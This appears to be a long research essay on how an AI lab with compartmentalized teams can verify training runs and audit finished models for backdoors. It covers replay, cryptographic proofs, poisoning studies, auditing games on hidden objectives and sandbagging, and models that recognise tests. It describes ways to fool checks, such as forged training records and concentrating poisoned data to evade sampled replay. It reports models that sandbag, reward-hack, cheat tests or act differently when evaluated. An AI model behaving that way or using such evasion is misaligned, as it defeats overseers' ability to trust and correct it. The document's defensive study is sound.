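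Changing the hardware adds more problems. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that some chips round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Some treat the very smallest numbers as zero. The same random seed gives different random numbers on different makes of chip, and changing the number of chips usually changes the order in which the program reads the data.

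The overhead of removing these differences depends on how much the second run may differ from the first. If it uses the same chips in the same arrangement, engineers only have to fix the order of additions in each sum. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists an overhead of 2% for doing this with Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for training large models. *DASH* (2026) reports a loss of up to 37.9% of throughput and describes a schedule that recovers some of it. Fixing the order may be enough for a lab that checks its own runs on its own machines.

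Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn wanted anyone to be able to check a training run on whatever computer they had. They trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 48 chips for about a month. Their software does every sum in the same order on every type of hardware, so a single consumer machine can replay any of the 80,957 training steps and get the same result, bit for bit. Training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. No single machine could feasibly replay the whole run, so they propose that many volunteers check different steps. To make that possible, they published the data, the code and a snapshot of the model for every 100 steps, which a compartmentalized lab would want to keep private.

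Rhyner and colleagues avoid the problem of order by making the sums exact. Their method multiplies four-bit numbers, and the chip adds the products in a wider format with 24 significant bits. If a sum can't need more than 24 bits, nothing gets rounded and the order makes no difference. This was true of 99.2% of the results from matrix multiplications. The software checks for this with little computation and uses a slower, exact method where it can't rule out rounding. Over 200 steps with a model of 8 billion weights, AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical results. On models of 8 to 14 billion weights, each step took 11.8% to 60.5% longer with larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer with smaller ones.

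Post-training is harder to repeat because the model often learns from answers it generated, and a replay has to reproduce those answers too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical answers from 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model, though this reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Another team reduced the loss to about 34% and extended the approach to reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards good answers. If the model also searches the web or talks to people during training, the lab would have to record the responses and feed them back in during the replay.

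None of this is an exact repeat of a frontier model's whole training run. But the obstacles seem to be cost and engineering effort, and both are smaller for a lab that replays the run on the machines it trained on.

### Replaying part of a run

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves snapshots of the model along with the data used between them. A verifier picks some of the snapshots, repeats the training from each one to the next, and checks that the result is close to the saved version, since rounding can prevent an exact match. Later researchers found ways to forge records that pass the check and take less computation to produce than honest training, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) recount in *SciCheck*.

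Nguyen and colleagues' system shows that a tolerance for rounding differences can let faked training pass. They trained small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. The trainer committed to hashes of the snapshots, and the verifier replayed ten segments of 50 steps each. For one type of network, ordinary rounding differences were so large that the verifier sometimes had to accept a replay that missed the recorded endpoint by up to 84% of the distance the weights had moved. In one faked run, a replayed segment passed even though the trainer had done only 35 of its 50 steps. If training were exactly repeatable, the verifier could require a perfect match.

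The system rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted the labels in the data or reversed some of the adjustments to the weights. But when the trainer skipped the last 10% of the run and made up the records, the system accepted between 31% and 47% of the fakes, depending on the network, mostly because none of the ten segments it checked fell in the faked part. A separate check on the statistics of each run was little better than chance at telling these fakes from honest runs.

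Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the network again. Most of that work was a complete reference run, which the verifier used for the statistics and to set the tolerance. Replaying the segments took less than 1.5 seconds. A lab with repeatable training could skip the reference run and would need only the replay, the slower deterministic software and considerable storage. If a snapshot takes 10 bytes per weight, as OPEN-1B's number formats imply, each snapshot of a model with a trillion weights would take 10 terabytes.

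Nguyen and colleagues also note that their protocol doesn't yet require each segment to start where the previous one ended, or the last one to end at the submitted model. A trainer could therefore save snapshots from an honest run and hand over a different model. Comparing hashes, as the release officer does between compartments, would close this gap.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, made replay work on larger language models, with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Their software runs alongside training:

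1. Before and after each update, it computes short fingerprints of the weights and of the optimiser (the part of the program that decides how far to move them). It also fingerprints the data for that update, and adds everything to a signed chain.
2. Only then does it draw a random number to decide whether to replay the update. In the experiments, it chose 1% of them.
3. If it chooses an update, it runs that update again and compares the results.

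A trainer can't limit cheating to the unchecked parts of a run, because the draw that decides what to check comes after the trainer has committed to the result. Each draw is separate, so the trainer never knows that the checks are over. With the system, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. When Liu and Sharma spread tampering evenly over the run in amounts large enough to poison a model, the system detected it almost every time.

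This approach comes closest to what a compartmentalized lab needs, because outsiders can check the chain without seeing the training method; they see only a hash of the program that performs the updates. Liu and Sharma assume a limit on the program's length to prevent anyone from hiding a dataset in it, but a short malicious rule might still fit.

The weak point is the program that draws the random numbers and signs the chain. It runs on the trainer's own machines, and the fast version relies on scrambled code that the trainer supposedly can't alter or imitate. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, but it is a bold one when the trainer is an entire company with skilled engineers and full control of the hardware. Inside a lab, the untrusted party may be only one team. A security team could then run the signing program on machines that the training team can't reach, so separation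 of duties would replace the scrambled code. The replaying machines would need the data and recipe, but their operators would only have to see whether the results matched.

### What a random sample catches

A random sample is much better at catching widespread tampering than a single change. If someone has altered m segments of a run and a lab replays a random fraction r of all the segments, the chance of replaying at least one altered segment is about 1 − (1 − r)^m.

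| Altered segments | Chance of detection, replaying 1% | Chance of detection, replaying 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

A saboteur would therefore try to alter as few segments as possible, and the 250 poisoned documents that Anthropic researchers found sufficient for a backdoor could fit in a single training step. During most of OPEN-1B's training, each step processed about 4.7 million tokens (words or word fragments), or about 3,500 documents at that model's average of 1,356 tokens per document. If a saboteur added one undeclared document to each of 250 steps, a lab replaying 1% of steps would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. If all 250 were in one step, the chance would fall to 1%. A backdoor taught in one step might fade during later training, but the lab shouldn't rely on that.

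A lab can improve its odds of catching tampering by choosing which parts of the run to replay. Suppose a sensitive fine-tuning stage uses 1% of the run's computing power. Replaying that whole stage would take about as much computing power as replaying a random 1% of the run, and would catch any undeclared change in the stage. This seems a sensible priority, given the risk of insiders poisoning post-training data. Random checks on pretraining would still be worthwhile, because without them a saboteur could target pretraining, knowing it wouldn't be checked.

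### Proofs and sealed chips

Checking a training run by replay requires a person or machine to have the data and the weights. A zero-knowledge proof removes that requirement. Software turns a training step into a huge set of equations. The trainer commits to the data and weights with fingerprints, then produces a short proof that values matching those fingerprints satisfy every equation. Anyone can check the proof within seconds without learning anything about the values.

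*zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for training deep neural networks. Liu and Sharma report that it takes under a second per update for a network of 10 million weights. Researchers have since reached much larger models by proving a lighter form of training. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report a system that does this for LoRA fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on one data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would therefore take roughly one and a half to three days, which is easily manageable for a lab. If the same ratio held for a month of full pretraining, the proof would take more than 80 years on the same chips. Peigné and colleagues published a proposal for frontier training in 2026, which Liu and Sharma class as a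 formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

Another difficulty, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, is that proofs of training hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, because anyone who checks the proof needs to know what it proves. This works well for a hospital with private records and a standard procedure, but a lab whose procedure is among its most valuable secrets would have to reveal it.

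Secure hardware is faster than a zero-knowledge proof. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a built-in key, and outsiders can check that signature against the manufacturer's records. Because the chip does ordinary arithmetic, the size of the model matters far less than it does for a zero-knowledge proof. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, argue that secure hardware can't by itself settle which data a trainer used. A program could fill that gap by hashing everything it loads, which would turn each team's entry in the release officer's chain into a statement signed by the machine. The lab would then rely on the manufacturer and on the sealed area resisting insiders with physical access to the machine.

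A mixture of methods suits a compartmentalized lab. Signed hashes add little enough overhead to use for every step, and a separate team can check a sample of pretraining and the whole of some shorter stages by replaying them. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense when an outsider has to check a small fine-tuning run and the recipe isn't secret.

### What labs say they do

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training and serving software that gives bit-for-bit repeatable results, which is part of what checking a training run requires. The software fixes the order of sums that chips had previously done in whatever order they finished, and DeepSeek calls the overhead minimal. DeepSeek's stated reasons are that repeatable training makes it easier to find faulty hardware and software, trace sudden jumps in the model's error, and keep post-training consistent. DeepSeek doesn't present the software as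 a way to prove how the model was made, and the description doesn't mention signed records or independent replay.

DASH describes repeatable training as increasingly standard in industry. If that is right, other labs may already have the hardest part in place for reasons unrelated to sabotage, and would mainly need to add signatures, stored snapshots and a separate team to replay runs. Labs seldom publish such details, so their silence isn't evidence that they don't replay runs. But until a lab says that it does, an outsider has no reason to assume that its signature on a release is based on a replay.

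### A faithful copy of a poisoned run

Even a perfect replay of an entire run would show only that the declared data and program produced these weights. If the declared data contain poison, the replay reproduces the backdoor exactly. A replay of the training run for DeepSeek's R1 would have reproduced the effect of Pliny's text in its training data. Similarly, retraining the student model from the same starting weights on the number sequences that made it fond of owls would produce the same fondness. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove biases from a model.

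Replay prevents a saboteur from training on data that appears in no record, which would otherwise be the easiest option. Any poisoned data must then be in a dataset whose hash the lab has already signed. If a tester later finds a suspicious phrase that changes the model's behaviour, investigators can search that dataset for it, and the hash will show whether anyone has altered the file since it was signed. If a trait was passed on through harmless-looking numbers written by another model, the search would find nothing, but a complete record would still identify that model.

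## Can tests on the finished model make up for missing knowledge?

A training run can be poisoned even if its record is perfect, so a lab might prefer to focus on examining the finished model. This would fit with its compartments, because an examiner could test the weights, system prompt, filters and serving software for weeks without seeing the data or the recipe. If the tests were good enough, the examiner could vouch for the model without knowing how the lab made it.

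### What no efficient test can find

This examiner would miss some backdoors however long the tests went on. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company could have hidden a backdoor in the classifier, and could then charge customers for advice on which small details to change to get their loans approved.

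"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that no efficient test can tell certain backdoored classifiers from ones without a backdoor. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't grow impractically fast as the problem gets bigger. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve some mathematical problems, and modern encryption relies on the same kind of assumption.

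One result is that any classifier can be given a backdoor that is undetectable to an examiner who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Even an examiner who could query both the original classifier and the backdoored version couldn't feasibly find a single input on which they differ. Further training doesn't necessarily remove this kind of backdoor. The other result holds even if the examiner has the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model: neural networks with a single hidden layer, and models that use random Fourier features, an older technique that passes the input through randomly chosen wave functions.

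Language models are far more complex than either, so the second result doesn't cover them. The first applies fairly directly to the safety filters in a released AI system, because they are classifiers. An examiner who is only allowed to send requests to a filter can't rule out a backdoor in it. This is a good reason to give examiners the filter's weights as well, although the weights may not be enough.

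### About 250 documents

An attacker doesn't need cryptography to plant a backdoor that is hard to find. Banerjee and Aarne's figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the number needed hardly changed between the smallest model and the largest. The largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, so the share an attacker had to control fell by a similar factor. The paper reports the same pattern for fine-tuning. Frontier models are much larger than the models tested, but nothing in the results suggests that size alone would protect them.

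An examiner can't count on finding the trigger by chance. A sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 would have 10^20 possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 3 million years. An examiner with the weights can search more efficiently by calculating which changes to an input make a suspicious answer more likely.

Defenders have a better chance against some backdoors planted through poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the backdoor. The training procedure must then learn the trigger rule from the examples, and a defender who has as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too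 hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but had a trigger rule the defender could not learn.

The argument doesn't help much before a release. It concerns working out the rule that triggers a backdoor, not discovering that one exists, and the defender needs examples of inputs that set the backdoor off. An examiner is unlikely to have these before anyone has seen the backdoor work. Kaneko also assumes that the defender knows the training procedure, which a compartmentalized lab may well keep from its examiners. The argument is more useful after an incident, when logs may contain enough examples. It then gives the lab a reason to show investigators the training procedure, even if testers couldn't see it earlier.

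### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

They start with a program that is supposed to add numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Suppose it keeps only the last two digits of each answer, and someone wants to know 20 + 30:

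1. The user picks a random number, such as 57.
2. The user asks the program for 20 + 57 and gets 77, then asks for 30 − 57 and gets 73, because counting wraps round at 100.
3. The user asks for 77 + 73 and gets 50, which is the right answer.

Each reply has an 85% chance of being correct, so all three are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common answer, which makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had corrupted the program's answer to 20 + 30 would gain nothing, because the user never asks that question.

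Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to machine learning, but their proofs require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The correct response to a request for legal advice or a computer program follows no such pattern, so the method doesn't yet work for language models. If someone found a version that did, a signatory could vouch that anything inserted into the model no longer works, rather than that nobody inserted anything. Users would be just as safe, and the signatory wouldn't need to know how the lab had trained the model.

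### Three teams out of four

Experiments on language models give a better idea of what examiners can find in practice. In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and another group tries to discover it. Anthropic researchers ran one in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how the training process scores answers, and that they had also trained to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

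One technique, introduced in the game, is to have the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Another is to have it continue plain text outside any conversation. Both can reveal information that a model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant.

Three successes out of four are encouraging, since the model had learned to resist discovery. But the game used only that one model, so it couldn't show how often the same teams would have reported a hidden problem in a model that had none.

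### What the examiners weren't told about Yew

In a later game, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined whether testers could detect sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A lab that misses sandbagging might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. AISI also added models that were not sandbagging.

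One team prepared five models, two of which did worse than they could on some tasks unless the input contained a "password". The other three did not, though two had distracting behaviors. A second team of three or four examiners received the weights and the test transcripts but knew nothing about the training. They had 160 person-hours to talk to the models, read their answers and study their activations. In a second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

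| Model | What it really was | Examiners' estimate that it was sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its abilities on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid its abilities on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

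The examiners classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. After the first phase they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two guilty models. Software that checked the models' activations for signs of deception had correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but it also reacted to harmless habits, and the examiners didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

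Yew is the clearest example of the problems missing knowledge can cause. It was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked suspiciously weak for its size. The examiners had an ordinary copy of the same small model for comparison, which they knew to be innocent. A one-line record of Yew's origin would have cleared it.

The rules prevented the examiners from working out which original model each of the five came from, because they could then have compared the two models' scores. An innocent model could score at most five percentage points below its original on the game's tasks, while a guilty one had to hide at least ten points of ability on at least one task. With the originals' scores, the examiners could probably have sorted all five correctly without seeing any training data.

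A compartmentalized lab could share this kind of information fairly safely, because it would reveal almost nothing about the recipe. Each team could sign for its model's test scores as well as its hash, and an examiner who doubted the scores could repeat the tests on the saved snapshot. Comparing scores between snapshots would miss a fault already in the earliest one, and it would work less well where a later stage was meant to change the model's abilities.

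Training the models also worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A single correct demonstration of a task brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that labs do this training as a precaution. They caution that models with passwords may be easier to correct than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

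The game is weak evidence about how often examiners fail in general, because it had one team of examiners and only two guilty models in the final round. The other team was also trying to fool the examiners, much as a malicious developer would, and accidental faults might be easier to find.

### A larger test with an AI examiner

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided the problem of small numbers by replacing the human examiners with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of the publicly available model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours were fairly obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain contexts, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers then trained the models not to confess.

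The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus messages the model wrote as the user | 53.2% |
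| Chat, plus answers whose opening words the examiner chose | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, a helper model wrote varied prompts for the agent. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. Adjusting activations toward honesty hindered the agent because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

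None of the three best techniques requires the weights. Tools that do require them helped with some models but never matched the best techniques that work without them. So withholding the weights may hinder an examiner less than one might expect, provided the examiner can control the raw text that goes into the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model. Some models learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations demonstrating it. In the easiest group, which had learned from documents, the best technique succeeded 86.6% of the time. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage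 points.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit catches 87% of hidden behaviours and never raises a false alarm, the chance that one remains is about 1.4%. If it catches only 22%, the chance is about 8%. An examiner who doesn't know how the lab trained the model may have done the same work in both cases and can't tell which figure applies.

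The best techniques partly make up for missing knowledge of a model's training by recovering some of it from the model. In one case, models had been trained to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this behaviour. But when the investigating agent had the models write messages as users, they wrote as Anthropic employees, because such people were common in the training data. The agent then tested how the models treated staff from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

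In other cases the agent found a clue but didn't know how to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the tests it expected. A tool that reads activations pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A note from the post-training team saying it had scored programming tasks with automatic tests might have been enough of a hint.

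These percentages aren't estimates for today's frontier models. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best current models, which would probably make better examiners. But every model in the benchmark had something to find, and an agent that makes ten guesses may be right once and wrong nine times. A real examiner would have to decide which suspicion was worth delaying a release for.

### Models that recognise a test

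All these methods depend on a model behaving in a test much as it does elsewhere. That assumption is getting weaker. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Anthropic read Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits to check whether the model acted differently when it thought it might be in a test. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse. This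 is a good objection, because a reader needs to know the size and direction of the change to adjust the audit's results.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to elicit cheating. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The post calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task. Still, an examiner who saw only the 7% would have badly underestimated how often the model cheated without that line. The 34% also comes from a test, so the rate in ordinary use could differ from both figures.

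### What the examiner could sign

An examiner who knows nothing about a model's history can still vouch for much of its behaviour. Tests on the released combination can support the claim that a particular fault is rare in particular conditions, as long as those conditions resemble real use and the examiner has checked whether signs that the model is being tested change the result. A lab could make that check routine by running important tests with and without such signs and publishing both fault rates.

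Tests can't show which inputs and steps produced the model, although they can cast doubt on a false record of how it was built. If a model keeps inventing users from a company that appears nowhere in its declared training data, someone should ask where it learned to do so. Confirming that these are the files the lab meant to release still requires hashes, because a substituted model could pass the same tests.

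Tests alone cannot support the claim that nobody inserted anything into the model. An examiner could truthfully sign a narrower statement: "We used these methods, which found 58% of the behaviours that researchers had planted in other models, and we found nothing." That is useful evidence, but the percentage means little unless the other models were trained in a similar way to this one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also relies on more than tests. It claims that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims. One is based on alignment tests, one on the specific processes Anthropic used to train the models, and two on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment. An examiner outside the compartments could use the test results and perhaps the general experience,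 but would have to take the claim about specific training processes on trust. The report separately claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

The sandbagging game suggests two additions to the experiment that compares testers inside and outside the compartments. Some of the models should be innocent, and one group of testers should get each model's origin and test scores but no training data. If this group classified 80% of the models correctly and testers with only the finished models classified 40%, about 25 models per group would usually be enough to show that the difference wasn't luck. With that result, a lab could give its examiners origins and scores and keep the recipe secret.

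## Can someone inside be trusted with the whole picture?

A lab could appoint an integrator who is cleared to see every compartment, instead of relying on an examiner outside them. The integrator could read the post-training data, suspect that it will interact badly with a new safety filter, and question both teams. The drawback is that one person then knows how the whole model is built.

### Reading without changing

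An integrator cleared only to read adds less risk than one who is also cleared to make changes. In the model of five people who approve their neighbours' changes, the chance that someone steals the whole recipe is about 4 in 100,000, and the chance of tampering is about 0.2%. Suppose an integrator joins them and, like each of the five, has a 2% chance of being corrupt. If the integrator can read everything but change nothing, the risk of theft rises to about 2%, while the risk of tampering stays at 0.2%. If the integrator can also make changes without approval, the risk of tampering rises to about 2.2%.

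Letting someone read everything is therefore a small risk for a lab that mainly fears sabotage, but a large one for a lab that mainly fears theft. A corrupt integrator could still tell an accomplice which kinds of poisoned data the filters miss, or sign for a model they knew to be bad. But a builder would have to make any harmful change and get it past an approver.

The integrator's account should not have write access to the real repositories. The integrator will need to run experiments, since NASA's reviewers showed how little a reviewer can do without tests. Those experiments can use copies of the data and snapshots, and nothing they produce should go into the release. The integrator should also be able to stop a release. A dishonest integrator could abuse this power to delay a launch, but everyone would notice.

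A lab could also require two people to be present whenever anyone opens the most sensitive files, much as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend from level 4. That would make copying harder, but it can't stop someone from remembering a short idea.

### One person, three people or ten

The lab then has to decide how many people should have this access. The table compares a single integrator, a team of three who each see everything, and the ten reviewers described earlier, who each see four of a model's ten components. Each person again has an assumed 2% chance of being corrupt, and the table counts only leaks through the reviewers.

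| Arrangement | Chance of losing the whole recipe | Average share of the recipe lost | Sets of three components that someone sees in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integrator | 2% | 2% | All 120 |
| Three integrators | 5.9% | 5.9% | All 120 |
| Ten reviewers with four components each | 0.02% | 7.8% | 40 |

With ten reviewers, the whole recipe is very unlikely to be stolen, because at least three of them would have to be corrupt and have seen every component between them. But four reviewers see each component, so on average the lab loses more of its recipe than it would with a single integrator. That makes ten reviewers a poor choice if one component is worth stealing on its own, as a good method for filtering data probably is.

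Rotating reviewers lets new people check each component and makes it harder for a saboteur to cultivate a reviewer. But reviewers remember what they have read, and one who moved to new components for each model could see all ten after three models. The lab would have to limit these moves or accept that its former reviewers know most of an older recipe.

Having three integrators instead of one triples the risk of theft, but they can catch each other's mistakes. If each would miss a dangerous interaction 40% of the time, and their misses were independent, all three would miss it only about 6% of the time. A team also copes better when someone leaves. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, from August 2026, lists OpenAI's head of safety systems among several recent departures. If a lab's only integrator resigned, the lab would lose its one overview of the model, and the integrator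 might take that knowledge to a competitor. For most labs, two or three people with full read access seem better than one or ten.

### The people who sign for nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons are a good test of whether anyone can vouch for a whole system under strict secrecy. Since the United States stopped underground test explosions in 1992, it has relied on experiments, computer simulations and expert judgement to check that its weapons work. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the annual assessment that resulted from this change.

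Every year, four officials report on the country's nuclear weapons. Three direct the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive part, and Sandia handles most of the rest. The fourth official is the commander of US Strategic Command, which plans how the military would use the weapons. Each must say how safe and reliable every type of weapon is, and whether the country needs to explode one to settle a doubt. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense add a joint letter with their own conclusions. By law, they must pass the four reports unaltered to the president, who sends them to Congress.

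The directors don't all sign for the same thing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons’ reliability* explains that Sandia's director assesses only the non-nuclear components the lab is responsible for. That claim is properly limited, and an AI lab's data team could make a similar one.

The directors don't redo the work either. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how Los Alamos prepares its director's letter. Staff write a report on each weapon that summarises existing evidence, without doing new calculations or experiments. The evidence includes surveillance, in which staff dismantle randomly chosen weapons from the stockpile and test the parts. The director reads the reports, hears from the managers of each weapon, and can order further reviews.

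The director also hears from two groups outside the chain of command. One is a "red team" of experts from all three laboratories, which by law must challenge the staff's assessments. The other is a group of four teams at Livermore, each independently assessing one of the weapons in Los Alamos's care. After one round of these briefings, a director wrote in a message published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, "It is because of these people that I confidently signed my name". This is very close to Hardwig's account of how people know things through others, except that the director has a second set of experts to compare with the first.

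The laboratories also share a method for deciding how much confidence is enough, called quantification of margins and uncertainties. For each factor that affects a weapon's performance, staff estimate the margin, which is how far the factor is from the point of failure, and how uncertain that estimate is. The margin should be comfortably larger than the uncertainty. Suppose an AI lab tolerates a certain fault in up to 1% of conversations and finds it in 0.4% of its tests, a margin of 0.6 percentage points. If the model could have recognised the tests and hidden another 0.8 points of faults as a result, the uncertainty exceeds the margin and nobody should sign off on the model yet.

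### How the stockpile assessment has fallen short

In 2007 the red teams could interview any employee without telling management first, and some members were retired, which made them more independent. But GAO found that they had no budgets of their own and couldn't run experiments or gather data, which was a serious weakness. They could only question the people who had done the work, so they were in much the same position as NASA's safety office before Challenger.

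According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), the laboratories' directors and the agency that oversees them started a stronger check in 2008, the cross-laboratory assessments, which Congress later authorised and funded. The visiting team builds its own computer model of the weapon instead of checking the home team's. If both teams get similar results from different assumptions, the results are more credible. If they disagree, they look for the reason and usually learn something about the weapon.

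The National Academies' report also describes an error that an outsider caught. Sandia's staff had made a mathematical mistake concerning a safety signal in a system that arms and fires a weapon, and in-house reviewers missed it. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem.

Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Reviewers sometimes recommended action that the Air Force or Navy declined to take, perhaps because of cost. The National Academies judged the laboratories' peer review healthy overall, but found that for most reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold them, who should take part or what to do with the findings. Some observers also worried that the two laboratories were becoming less independent of each other as staff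 moved between them and they shared more computer code.

There are also weaknesses in how the people who sign are informed. The Secretary of Energy received an extensive briefing before signing the joint letter, but the Secretary of Defense received no formal briefing and relied on staff to mention any problems. At Los Alamos, the Livermore teams brief the director in August and the director signs by the end of September, but the teams' written reports don't arrive until December. Surveillance backlogs also limited how complete the laboratories' assessment could be.

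The directors have disagreed in writing, which is reassuring. The 2005 assessment recorded that the heads of Los Alamos and Livermore differed over whether their scientific tools were adequate. GAO's 2006 report *Nuclear Weapons* found that the laboratories had also interpreted their shared method differently. If officials could have edited the letters into a single agreed text, the president might never have learned of the disagreement.

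The letters' accuracy is hard to judge because the assessment is meant to let the country do without full tests, and without those tests nobody can easily discover that a letter expressing confidence was wrong. The process is better evidence about how to organise sign-off under secrecy than about whether the sign-off is correct.

The U.S. weapons program does show that strict secrecy can coexist with people who see a whole weapon. The United States guards its weapon designs against the same foreign intelligence services that worry AI labs, yet it lets teams from one laboratory examine another's weapons in depth. Congress also requires the red teams to include outside experts. An AI lab that says its secrets are too valuable to share with any integrator is claiming to need stricter internal division than the weapons laboratories do.

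The comparison is limited because the weapons have been in the stockpile for decades and each assessment takes about 14 months, whereas an AI lab may change a safety filter two days after a release. The weapons laboratories deal with part of this problem by separating certification from assessment. A weapon stays certified until someone withdraws the certification or retires the weapon, and each year the laboratories assess only whether it still meets its original standards. An AI lab could likewise examine everything when it has new weights, then do a shorter assessment each time it changes the system prompt or filters.

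An AI lab also has no equivalent of Livermore, but it could create a rival team internally, with its own tests and its own copies of the snapshots. The weapons laboratories' teams are more willing to be frank in their cross-assessments because the results go to the director who asked for them and no funding depends on them. In a competition for a new warhead, the same laboratories criticised each other's designs in front of officials, and they were still resentful years later.

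### Keeping the water out

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, gives nobody the job of judging everything. In April 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving trial, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy created SUBSAFE later that year to certify only the structures and systems that keep water out or bring a flooded submarine back to the surface, not the submarine's ability to fight.

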